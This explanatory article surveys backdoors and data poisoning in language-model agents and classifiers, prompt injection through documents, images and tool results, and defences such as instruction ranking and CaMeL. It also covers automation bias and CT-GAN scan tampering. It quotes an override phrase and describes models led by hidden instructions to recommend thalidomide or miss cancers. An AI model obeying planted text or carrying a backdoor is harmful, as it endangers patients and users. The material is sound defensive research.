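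The researchers tried only fixed commands. They did not show, for example, that poisoned text could teach an agent to write subtly insecure code suited to each project, which would be harder to spot than one suspicious download.

### What ordinary testing cannot see

Hu and colleagues' poisoned models looked normal without the trigger. On a standard set of command-line tasks, they never issued the malicious command. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. A company choosing between them on those scores would have had no reason to avoid the poisoned models.

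As with the backdoored loan model, testing on held-back records wouldn't expose the clinic's backdoor, and a larger clean test set would only make the clinic more confident in its model. Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. If it were a string of ten lower-case letters, there would be 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 guesses a second would take about 4,500 years.

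Inspecting the data before training has limits too. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that one kind of poison survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. However, its success depended on its share of the data rather than the number of examples.

A buyer who receives the finished model can also examine its weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that in some circumstances this examination will not reveal a backdoor. They imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train its loan classifier. The company secretly sells a service that tells applicants how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the loan.

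Their first construction can add a backdoor to any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier checks whether small details of the application form a valid signature, and if they do, it gives the answer the company wants. However many applications the bank submits, without the key it has no practical way to find one that the altered classifier treats differently from the original. This guarantee holds only if the bank can't look inside the model, where the signature check might be visible.

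The second construction hides the backdoor even from a bank that has the weights and the training data. Many training methods start from random numbers. The company runs the correct method on the correct data but replaces those numbers with chosen ones that look random. Telling the chosen numbers from random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

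Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible "under standard cryptographic assumptions", but their proof also assumes a dishonest trainer who controls the random numbers or the model itself. The result for a bank with full access to the model covers two fairly simple types of model, not the large networks behind chatbots. The proof also doesn't cover an outsider who can only add documents to a training set. Goldwasser and colleagues say that poisoning the data would probably leave detectable traces, because statistical methods can find some of them.

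The proof also limits what tests with adversarial examples can show. Suppose someone invented a training method that made classifiers fully resistant to small changes in their inputs. If a dishonest trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in such a classifier, a buyer could receive a model that looked fully resistant but had an adversarial example for every input. To rule that out, the buyer would need to check how the trainer had produced the model, including where the random numbers came from.

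For backdoors planted through poisoned data, Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reached a more encouraging result in October 2026. The argument covers attacks in which the rule for recognising a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples:

1. The attacker supplies a number of examples, some with the trigger and some without, labelled accordingly.
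2. Training on them produces a model that can recognise the trigger in new inputs.
3. The training procedure has therefore learned the attacker's rule from those examples.
4. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

If the secret rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was as hard as a cryptographic problem.

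However, this argument assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger, and Kaneko's result does not cover detecting whether a model has a backdoor. A bank might get such examples by investigating a fraud. Before then, it would have the model's weights and a good test score, but no way to know which applications to examine.

Large amounts of crudely poisoned data can visibly damage a model, as happened with the warfarin predictions. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a paper on health systems, describes compromised models as indistinguishable from harmless ones under standard testing conditions. That description doesn't fit every compromised model, but it does fit those with the triggered backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted. A security-conscious developer would have needed different tests to find them.

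## Why do language models follow instructions hidden in the text they read?

A language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and any documents it needs as one sequence of text. Nothing in the model forces it to treat these parts differently, so someone who can put a sentence into one of the documents can give the model instructions. The attacker doesn't need to influence the model's training, as they would to plant a backdoor.

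In direct prompt injection, the user types the attack. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of someone who tells a hospital's model to ignore its previous instructions and list all patients diagnosed with HIV. In indirect injection, the attacker writes text that the model will later process for an innocent user, and may never use the system themselves.

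### One sequence, no boundary

A model first splits text into tokens. It then gives every possible next token a probability that depends on all the tokens so far:

P(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₖ)

The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation. The calculation has no separate input for commands. Developers insert special markers to show where the user's message or a retrieved document begins, but these markers are tokens too. The model has learned from examples to give them some weight, and other text in the sequence can outweigh them.

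Instruction tuning makes the problem worse, because a request inside a document looks much like one from a user.

Suppose a company has an assistant that summarises documents for its staff. A supplier's delivery report contains an instruction, in tiny grey type, for anyone summarising it to end by praising the canteen's blueberry muffins. An employee asks the assistant to summarise the report.

1. **Retrieval.** Search software compares the request with passages in the company's files and selects the closest matches. It picks the supplier's passage because the passage really is about deliveries, and the planted sentence comes with it. Converting the file to plain text removes the font size and colour, so the sentence is now as prominent as the rest.
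2. **Prompt assembly.** A program joins the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the passage into one text, with markers between them.
3. **Output.** The model writes the summary token by token. After the last fact about deliveries it would normally stop, but the planted sentence has made a remark about muffins much more probable. If the model writes one, the employee gets an accurate summary with a strange ending.

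The search software and the assembly program both worked correctly. The employee would probably laugh at the muffins but might never notice if the planted sentence had told the model to leave out the late deliveries.

### Why the comparison with databases misleads

Database programmers solved a problem that looks similar. A lender's website might build a query by pasting a typed surname into a command:

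`SELECT * FROM loans WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

If a visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead of a surname, the first quotation mark ends the surname early and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns every loan. A parameterised query prevents this. The developer sends `SELECT * FROM loans WHERE surname = ?` and supplies the surname separately. The database has already fixed the structure of the command, so it searches for the visitor's entire input as a surname.

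Vassilev and colleagues compared prompt injection to this attack, SQL injection, because both mix data with instructions. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the Centre, because it encourages security specialists to expect an equally complete remedy. A database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can keep them separate. A language model only predicts the next token in a sequence, so even if a developer sent the delivery report separately, the report would have to join that sequence before the model could summarise it.

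Marking documents as data, or training a model to give them less authority, therefore only makes an attack less likely to work. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix, and prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what a confused model can do.

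The two comparisons are compatible, since Vassilev and colleagues were describing the cause of the weakness and David C mainly discusses the remedy. The article also names CaMeL, a system that separates commands from data, as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. But CaMeL separates them in the software around the model, because the model itself has no built-in way to do so.

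### Memory and connected tools

The planted sentence stays in the sequence for the rest of the conversation. If the employee next asks for a list of the supplier's strengths, the muffins could appear again. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes prompt injection as an earlier prompt having undue influence on a later response.

Some assistants also save notes for future conversations. If the model saves "include canteen recommendations in summaries", the software will insert that note into new prompts long after the supplier's report is gone. Nothing in the note shows where it came from, so the model may treat it as the employee's own preference. *AgentSys* (2026) describes a defence that instead keeps the main agent's working memory short and leaves out the reasoning from smaller tasks, which gives planted text fewer chances to influence later steps.

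When a model has tools, the same mistake can affect more than text. An agent sends an email by writing a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that a program then carries out. Anyone who controls the agent's text can therefore control its actions, and could plant a sentence to make it send the report to an outsider. David C advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant would lose access to the company's files while reading a stranger's email.

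The rule is harder to apply when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attack in which a database agent retrieves planted text and passes it to a coordinating agent. Both treat the text as untrusted data. The coordinator then includes it in a request to an email agent, which treats the whole request as a trusted command and sends private information to the attacker.

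### Unsafe medical advice

People regularly report prompt injection in working systems, as David C notes, but controlled experiments make it easier to measure how often an attack changes an answer. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), published in *JAMA Network Open* in December, tested whether hidden instructions could make models recommend unsafe treatments. Its 12 scenarios included red ginseng for a patient with diabetes, oxycodone (a strong opioid) for a tension headache, and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

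Each simulated conversation had six turns. The patient described a complaint, answered questions and asked for treatment, then received a recommendation, asked whether it was safe and got follow-up advice. In half the conversations, software added hidden instructions to the patient's message at the third turn. Some instructions used details of the case to make the treatment look suitable, while others cited invented studies or guidelines. The researchers ran each scenario three times on each of three inexpensive models, with and without the attack:

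12 scenarios × 3 models × 3 runs × 2 conditions = 216 conversations

The attack produced the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with four of 108 without it. Under attack, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite made the recommendation every time. Claude 3 Haiku made it in 30 of 36 conversations, and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the bad advice persisted to the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety.

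The paper also reports a 91.7% success rate for the most dangerous scenarios, or 33 of 36 conversations. But it lists five such scenarios, which would make 45 conversations, so this figure and the next category's, 42 of 45, seem to be swapped. If so, the correct rate would be 93.3%.

In October 2025 the team tested the thalidomide scenario on three leading models, adding the hidden instructions to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. The test covered only 15 runs of one scenario, and newer models have been released since, so it shows little more than that these flagship models were vulnerable at the time.

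No real patients or clinicians took part, so the study can't show whether anyone would have followed the advice. Lee and colleagues assumed an attacker using something like a malicious browser extension, which changes messages before they reach the model. Such an extension could probably also change the answer on the patient's screen directly, without manipulating the model. And because the hidden text arrived as part of the patient's message, training a model to give users more authority than documents would not have helped it reject the text. The study better supports the claim that models accept false medical evidence than the claim that outsiders can easily deliver it.

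### Hidden text in cancer images

Many models can also read text in pictures, so attackers can hide instructions there. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used 18 images of visible, confirmed cancers. Nine showed liver lesions on CT, MRI or ultrasound scans, and the others showed skin cancers, tumours of the digestive tract and tissue slides.

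The researchers asked four general-purpose models to describe each image. They then added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They put this instruction in the typed prompt, in the image itself or in another image shown just before it. Some of the instructions in the images were easy to see, while others were tiny or had so little contrast that a person would easily miss them.

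| Model | Lesions missed without the instruction | Lesions missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

On the liver images, the attack raised the share of missed lesions by an average of 58 percentage points for CT, 49 for MRI and 32 for ultrasound. Tiny or faint text worked about as well as conspicuous text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text worked less well on the two Claude models.

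This attack requires much less skill than designing altered pictures, as Szegedy and colleagues did. The attacker needs only a sentence in plain English, not a gradient, a substitute model or any knowledge of the weights. That sentence would have had no effect on a classifier that couldn't read.

Clusmann and colleagues also asked a second copy of each model to look for malicious content and correct the first answer. This didn't help with three of the four models, perhaps because the second copy saw the same hidden instruction in the image. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to behave ethically worked better, reducing the attack's success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

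The experiment tested 2024 models on single images, not a working hospital system. Even when nobody interfered, the models missed between a sixth and two-fifths of obvious cancers, so a hospital would already have had good reason not to rely on them.

### Training models to rank instructions

One remedy changes the model. Its developers train it to follow a ranking in which system instructions from the model's provider come first, then those of the application's developer, then the user's, and finally anything that arrives through a tool, such as a web page or a retrieved document. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a study from OpenAI, define the ranking by narrowing down the acceptable answers. If A is the set of answers still acceptable and C is the set that satisfies the next instruction in the ranking, then

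new A = answers in both A and C, if there are any; otherwise A stays the same

If the developer of the summariser asks for no more than 100 words and the employee asks for bullet points, the model can do both. If the supplier's report contains an instruction to write 500 words, the model can't follow it without breaking the developer's limit, so it should ignore that instruction. But the rule, read literally, would still allow the model to obey the muffin sentence, because it can praise muffins in bullet points and within 100 words. To prevent this, the developer would also have to tell the model not to follow instructions in documents.

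Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts of this kind:

1. They give the model a simple, high-ranking instruction, such as never revealing a PIN.
2. A second model writes a lower-ranking message designed to make the first one break the rule, tests it and revises it several times.
3. A short program checks whether the answer obeyed the higher-ranking instruction.
4. Training makes obedient answers more likely.

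They included harmless requests that merely looked forbidden, since a model can otherwise score well by refusing everything.

They then hired 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success. The testers broke the rules in 36.2% of tasks with the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% with the trained version, although they made more attempts per task against the trained one. Adding a second model to check the answers reduced the trained version's rate to 7.1%. These tasks tested conflicts between instructions in general. On OpenAI's own collection of planted instructions, the model resisted 44% before training and 100% after, but on a public test, CyberSecEval 2, it improved only from 88% to 91%. The OpenAI collection is fixed, so a perfect score doesn't show how well the model would resist new attacks. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model specifically against the improved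 GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

The training had little effect on the model's usefulness. Its score on a difficult science test stayed at 83%. Its answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%, and a measure of how much users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

Newer models have improved too, though published results don't always measure resistance to planted text. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September 2026, is much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaking is when users persuade a model to ignore its safeguards, which is a different problem from instructions that a stranger has hidden in a document. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 resists direct injection better, and recommends separate tests for uploads,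 browsing tools and other connections.

### Keeping commands away from untrusted text

The other remedy leaves the model as it is and changes the system around it. CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, came from researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich in 2025. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that companies can use it even if they can't retrain or inspect the model. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it divides the work, which for an employee who wants the delivery report summarised and emailed to a colleague called Priya would go roughly like this:

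1. A planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program to find the report, have it summarised and send the summary to Priya.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls itself.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the report and returns a summary. It can't call tools or send instructions back to the planning model.
4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or blocks the call.

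A planted order to email the report to a competitor has no effect because the program contains no such step. The tags help stop a subtler attack, in which the planted text changes the data used in a legitimate step. For example, if the program looks up Priya's address in the report, an attacker could put a different address there. The policy can block the program from sending anything to an address from an untrusted document.

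CaMeL controls what an agent does, but the summary could still end with the muffins, because the quarantined model reads its instructions and the untrusted text as one sequence, as any language model does. Text hidden in a liver scan could still make it describe a diseased liver as healthy. Only a policy that kept such answers out of important decisions would help.

Several 2026 studies measured the drawbacks of this protection. *AgentSys* used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 harder tasks in which the agent has to change its plan after reading something, and some of the outside text contains instructions it needs. The study also tested Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to follow the user's request rather than instructions in outside data, which is a simple form of ranking.

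| Study | Model and remedy | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys* | GPT-4o-mini, no defence | 30.66% | 63.54% |
| *AgentSys* | GPT-4o-mini with CaMeL | 0% | 29.97% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o, no defence | 37.80% | 53.33% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o with CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.3, no defence | 11.91% | 10.00% |
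| Li and colleagues | Meta SecAlign | 8.98% | 55.00% |

CaMeL stopped every attack in these tests, but the number of completed tasks fell by more than half in the first study and to zero in the second. The drop to zero is partly a result of the test's design. CaMeL writes its program before it reads anything, and all of Li and colleagues' tasks require a change of plan, compared with only six of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo.

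Meta SecAlign was far more useful, although its jump from 10% to 55% is too large to credit to security training with any confidence. Its remaining failures matter more than the single figure suggests. If an attacker could plant 20 messages, each with an independent 9% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.91²⁰ ≈ 85%

Li and colleagues used a simple, fixed attack, so a determined opponent might do better. Many defences added to finished models have failed once attackers adapted to them, as Ma, Li and colleagues found in *AutoDojo* (2026) when they tested ten defences on five models.

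Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and measured the effects of its two parts, the two-model split and the policy checks, separately. When nobody attacked, GPT-5.2 completed 66.7% of the tasks with the split alone and 37.5% with the checks added. Another model fell from 70.8% to the same 37.5%. The samples were small, with a margin of error of more than 20 points either way. The split alone stopped all but one of the 240 attacks on GPT-5.2 that ran to completion, so the policy checks prevented few extra attacks relative to the drop in completed tasks.

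They also found gaps in CaMeL's tagging. Suppose a program sets a label to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never happens, so CaMeL doesn't mark the label as secret, even though anyone who sees it learns that the balance is high.

Garby and colleagues' own system tracks such cases and comes with a machine-checked proof. It completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs across three models. It keeps more of its usefulness partly because the planning model can approve certain uses of untrusted data before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also predicts that CaMeL will lose less usefulness as models get better at planning, so the loss may be temporary, at least for tasks that an agent can plan in advance.

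### A flaw or the source of the usefulness?

In both attacks that beat Garby and colleagues' system, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent followed the instructions in the file, as the user had asked.

Users often want an assistant to follow instructions in the text it reads, such as when they ask it to pay an attached bill, follow an installation guide or deal with whatever is in the inbox. Li and colleagues give the example of a checkout page with an instruction to log in first, which an agent has to follow to buy anything. In their tests, one filter that looked for planted instructions left agents able to complete fewer than 2% of tasks, because it couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from harmful ones. Requests to do whatever a document says save users the most effort, but Ma and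 colleagues found that attacks worked much more often with these requests than when users named the action themselves.

The shared channel also lets a developer adapt a model by writing a few sentences, and lets a user correct it halfway through a task. It suits the text that models learn from, too. Web pages mix commands, examples and facts without labelling them, so a model that kept commands strictly apart would have needed trillions of words of a different kind of training data, which nobody had. Neglect is therefore a weak explanation for the shared channel itself.

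Neglect better explains how developers used the channel. Database programmers had known for decades what can happen when data and commands mix. Yet David C describes developers who combine their instructions with untrusted text and then rely on the answer as if a firm boundary separated the two. Researchers named prompt injection in 2022, and OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions in 2024. Some of the delay was probably avoidable, since Guo and colleagues' results show that such training can remove much of the weakness with few drawbacks.

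An assistant that only summarises delivery reports for an employee doesn't need permission to send email, and the employee loses nothing if the developer removes it. If the assistant also answers the employee's email, it does need that permission, and the developer has to either make it check each message with the employee or accept that it may sometimes follow instructions in a stranger's email.

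## How does a manipulated output become a wrong decision?

A program can act on a model's output automatically, as an agent does when it sends an email, or a person can read the output and decide what to do. A program applies its rules to whatever output it receives. A person may notice that something is wrong, but in experiments people often accept false outputs, even after training in the limits of AI.

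### When a program acts on the score

Suppose a lender's software approves any application with a predicted repayment probability of at least 0.80. An attack that raises scores by 0.05 gets an applicant at 0.77 approved and does nothing for one at 0.60. If s is the honest score, Δ the attacker's change and c the cut-off, the decision flips when

s < c ≤ s + Δ

The damage depends on how many attackers would score just below the cut-off without cheating, which a general measure such as ROC AUC doesn't show. Raising the cut-off to 0.85 would stop the applicant at 0.77 but give one at 0.82 a new reason to cheat.

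A cautious lender might send applications with scores between 0.60 and 0.80 to a loan officer. This review catches many accidental errors in borderline cases, but an attacker who can push a score above 0.80 avoids it. Strong attacks often produce wrong outputs with high confidence scores, as the attacks on handwritten digits did.

The problem gets worse when one system's output becomes another's input. A lender might process a payslip like this:

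1. An image classifier examines a photograph of the payslip and gives a probability of 0.81 that it is genuine.
2. Software converts anything above 0.80 into "income verified: yes".
3. The credit model receives the "yes" as one of its fields, without the photograph or the 0.81.
4. Another program uses the credit model's score to set a borrowing limit.

The second step throws away the classifier's doubt. If the credit model is a logistic regression that gives the "verified" field a weight of 1.2, a "yes" multiplies the odds of repayment by e^1.2, or about 3.3. An applicant with a probability of 0.60 has odds of 1.5, so a forged payslip that passes the first step gives

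odds ≈ 1.5 × 3.3 ≈ 5, and probability ≈ 5 / (1 + 5) ≈ 0.83

This is enough for automatic approval. The credit model handled its input correctly, so an engineer who tested it separately would find nothing wrong.

Adding a second payslip classifier helps only if the two fail on different forgeries. If each misses 10% of forgeries and their errors are independent, 1% get past both. If they have learned the same fragile patterns, a forgery that gets past one will often get past the other, and the share that gets past both could be close to 10%.

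### Why average accuracy hides an attack

A screening model that is 99% accurate makes about 100 errors in 10,000 cases. If an attacker forces one approval that the model would otherwise have correctly refused, it makes 101, and its accuracy falls to 98.99%. That is a change of 0.01 percentage points. The number of honest errors varies far more than this by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10 errors

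A lender could mistake even 20 forced approvals for bad luck. If each loan were for $40,000, it could lose up to $800,000. The errors would not show up in its figures until the borrowers stopped paying.

Developers also usually measure accuracy on honest inputs, which leaves attacks out altogether. To estimate the risk, a lender would need

expected loss = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

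and an ordinary accuracy score supplies none of these numbers.

An average can also hide a serious error within a single case, with no attacker involved. Learned models can speed up brain MRI four- to tenfold by reconstructing the image from less data. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) warns that such models can erase a lesion or invent tissue while standard image-quality scores miss both errors. Those scores average over pixels. A 10-by-10-pixel lesion covers only 0.15% of a 256-by-256-pixel image, so losing it barely affects the average. A radiologist or screening model then works from an image that doesn't show the lesion.

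Of the 263 studies that Mai and colleagues reviewed, only 18 recorded both an image-quality score and a human reader's assessment of the same data. The number may be higher, since they classified the studies from titles, abstracts and index terms. Still, most of this research apparently cannot show whether an image with a good score is safe to use.

### When a person relies on the output

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where imperfect automated guidance made some crews complacent. In medicine, this bias can lead to wrong treatment. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study of heart tracings that machines had wrongly labeled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the false reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood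 thinners.

Experienced radiologists are less easily misled by wrong AI suggestions than inexperienced ones, but they still make many more mistakes because of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, discusses an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI product that they believed was real. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Radiologists who used a real system with this error rate for months would probably learn to distrust it.

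*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half were offered the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

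Without knowing which group an answer came from, three physicians scored its reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given error-free recommendations favored the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed ones.

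These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in the other three was about 23 points, twice the unadjusted overall gap of 11.6. Some physicians also never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

However, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how much of the difference in scores came from bad advice misleading physicians and how much came from their missing out on good advice.

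Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases again contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

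The warning raised scores by 7.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be large or very small. The trial report is still a preprint, and the trial tested both parts of the warning together, so it doesn't show whether the benchmark figure helped.

In both trials the researchers planted the errors themselves, so the results measure how much physicians rely on bad advice. They don't measure the success of an attack. The chance that an attack leads to a wrong decision is

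chance that the attack changes the output × chance that the person then follows it

and the trials are about the second factor only. The experiments with hidden instructions in medical chatbots are about the first. Multiplying the two sets of results would be misleading, because the models, cases and users were different.

The traffic light might also work less well against an attacker. In the trial, only ChatGPT's recommendation contained the error. If someone had planted false evidence in the patient's record, the three checking models could have read the same evidence and given the bad advice a green light.

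Reliance on AI advice varied widely in other experiments. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 cases before and after seeing AI advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3% and wrong advice lowered it by 7%. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported trusting them less. The dermatologists were specialists doing a familiar task and had already chosen an answer, which may explain much of the difference. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of many such experiments, also found that experts and people with more self-confidence were less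 likely to follow wrong advice.

### Scans with cancers added or removed

A doctor who ignores the AI and looks at the scan can still go wrong if an attacker has altered the scan. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, built software that adds lung cancers to CT scans or removes them. It uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces fake images and the other learns to spot them, so that the fakes improve. The attack works in five main steps:

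1. Find a suitable place in the lung, or the tumour to remove, and cut out a small cube around it.
2. Rescale the cube to 32 points on each side and blank out the middle.
3. Have the network fill the gap so that it fits the surrounding tissue. One version learned from cancerous nodules and another from healthy lungs.
4. Add noise like the scanner's own, to hide blurring.
5. Blend the cube back into the scan.

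The researchers then asked three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to diagnose 80 complete scans. The researchers had added cancer to 30 scans and removed it from 30 others. The remaining 20 were genuine, half of them with cancer. The radiologists didn't know about the tampering.

The radiologists made one error in 60 readings of the genuine scans, a missed cancer. But they diagnosed cancer in 99% of the readings where it had been added, and judged 94% of the patients whose cancer had been removed from the scan to be healthy. (The paper's detailed counts give 81 of 90 readings for removals, which is 90%.) They judged that all of the added cancers needed follow-up, and that a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. A false image could therefore have led to an operation, with an experienced specialist approving every step.

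Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. Added cancers still fooled them 60% of the time and removed cancers 87%, according to the paper's introduction, though its results section gives 70% and 90%. The radiologists also mistook genuine findings for fakes. When the researchers used a cruder method, pasting tumours into ten scans, one radiologist caught every fake but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

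A prize-winning AI screening model did no better. It found cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 with tumours removed, although the paper's introduction claims that the attack fooled it every time. If a hospital had used this model to check its radiologists, or its radiologists to check the model, both would have been judging the same altered scan.

The radiologists weren't using a learning algorithm, so their mistakes are better explained by neglected security in the hospital's computer systems than by the design of early algorithms. In a test at a working hospital, Mirsky and colleagues secretly attached a device to a CT scanner's network, then intercepted and altered scans, which travelled without encryption. The standard file format allowed a scanner to add a digital signature that would reveal later changes, but the researchers had never seen a hospital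 imaging system use it.

Making false images has since become easier. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) report in *MedForge* that image editors controlled by written instructions can now add lesions to real scans or remove existing ones. They consider existing defences inadequate for healthcare.

Recent reader studies have mostly tested whether radiologists can recognise AI-generated images. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports that only seven of the radiologists noticed that some images were artificial before being told. Once they knew, they classified 75% of one image set and 70% of the other correctly. Years of experience made no difference. According to JUCM,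 an urgent-care journal, the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images, so a convincing fake fracture would probably get the same diagnosis as a real one.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, had models add disease to a real, healthy X-ray, which is closer to Mirsky's kind of tampering. Four radiologists identified 34.0% of these images as fake, compared with 56.1% of those the models made from a written description alone. The radiologists also called 7.6% of genuine X-rays fake.

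That false-alarm rate would make checking by eye impractical. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 100,000 X-rays were forged. At these rates the radiologists would catch

100 × 0.340 = 34 forgeries

and raise

99,900 × 0.076 ≈ 7,592 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 224 would be real. Radiologists would probably suspect far fewer images in practice than in a study where four-fifths were synthetic, but they would then also miss more forgeries. A signature check would be more reliable and take none of their time, as long as the scanner signed the image before anyone could alter it.

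### Explanations that persuade

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people catch wrong outputs, although Huawei's white paper named a lack of explainability as one root cause of AI insecurity. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked without AI, while others received GPT-4's advice in one of three forms. The researchers planted none of the model's mistakes.

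| Form of advice | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Where the table gives a range, the two figures are for wrong diagnoses with correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses adopted the wrong first choice more than twice as often as those in the other groups, even though such a list looks like good medical practice and might be expected to make them more careful.

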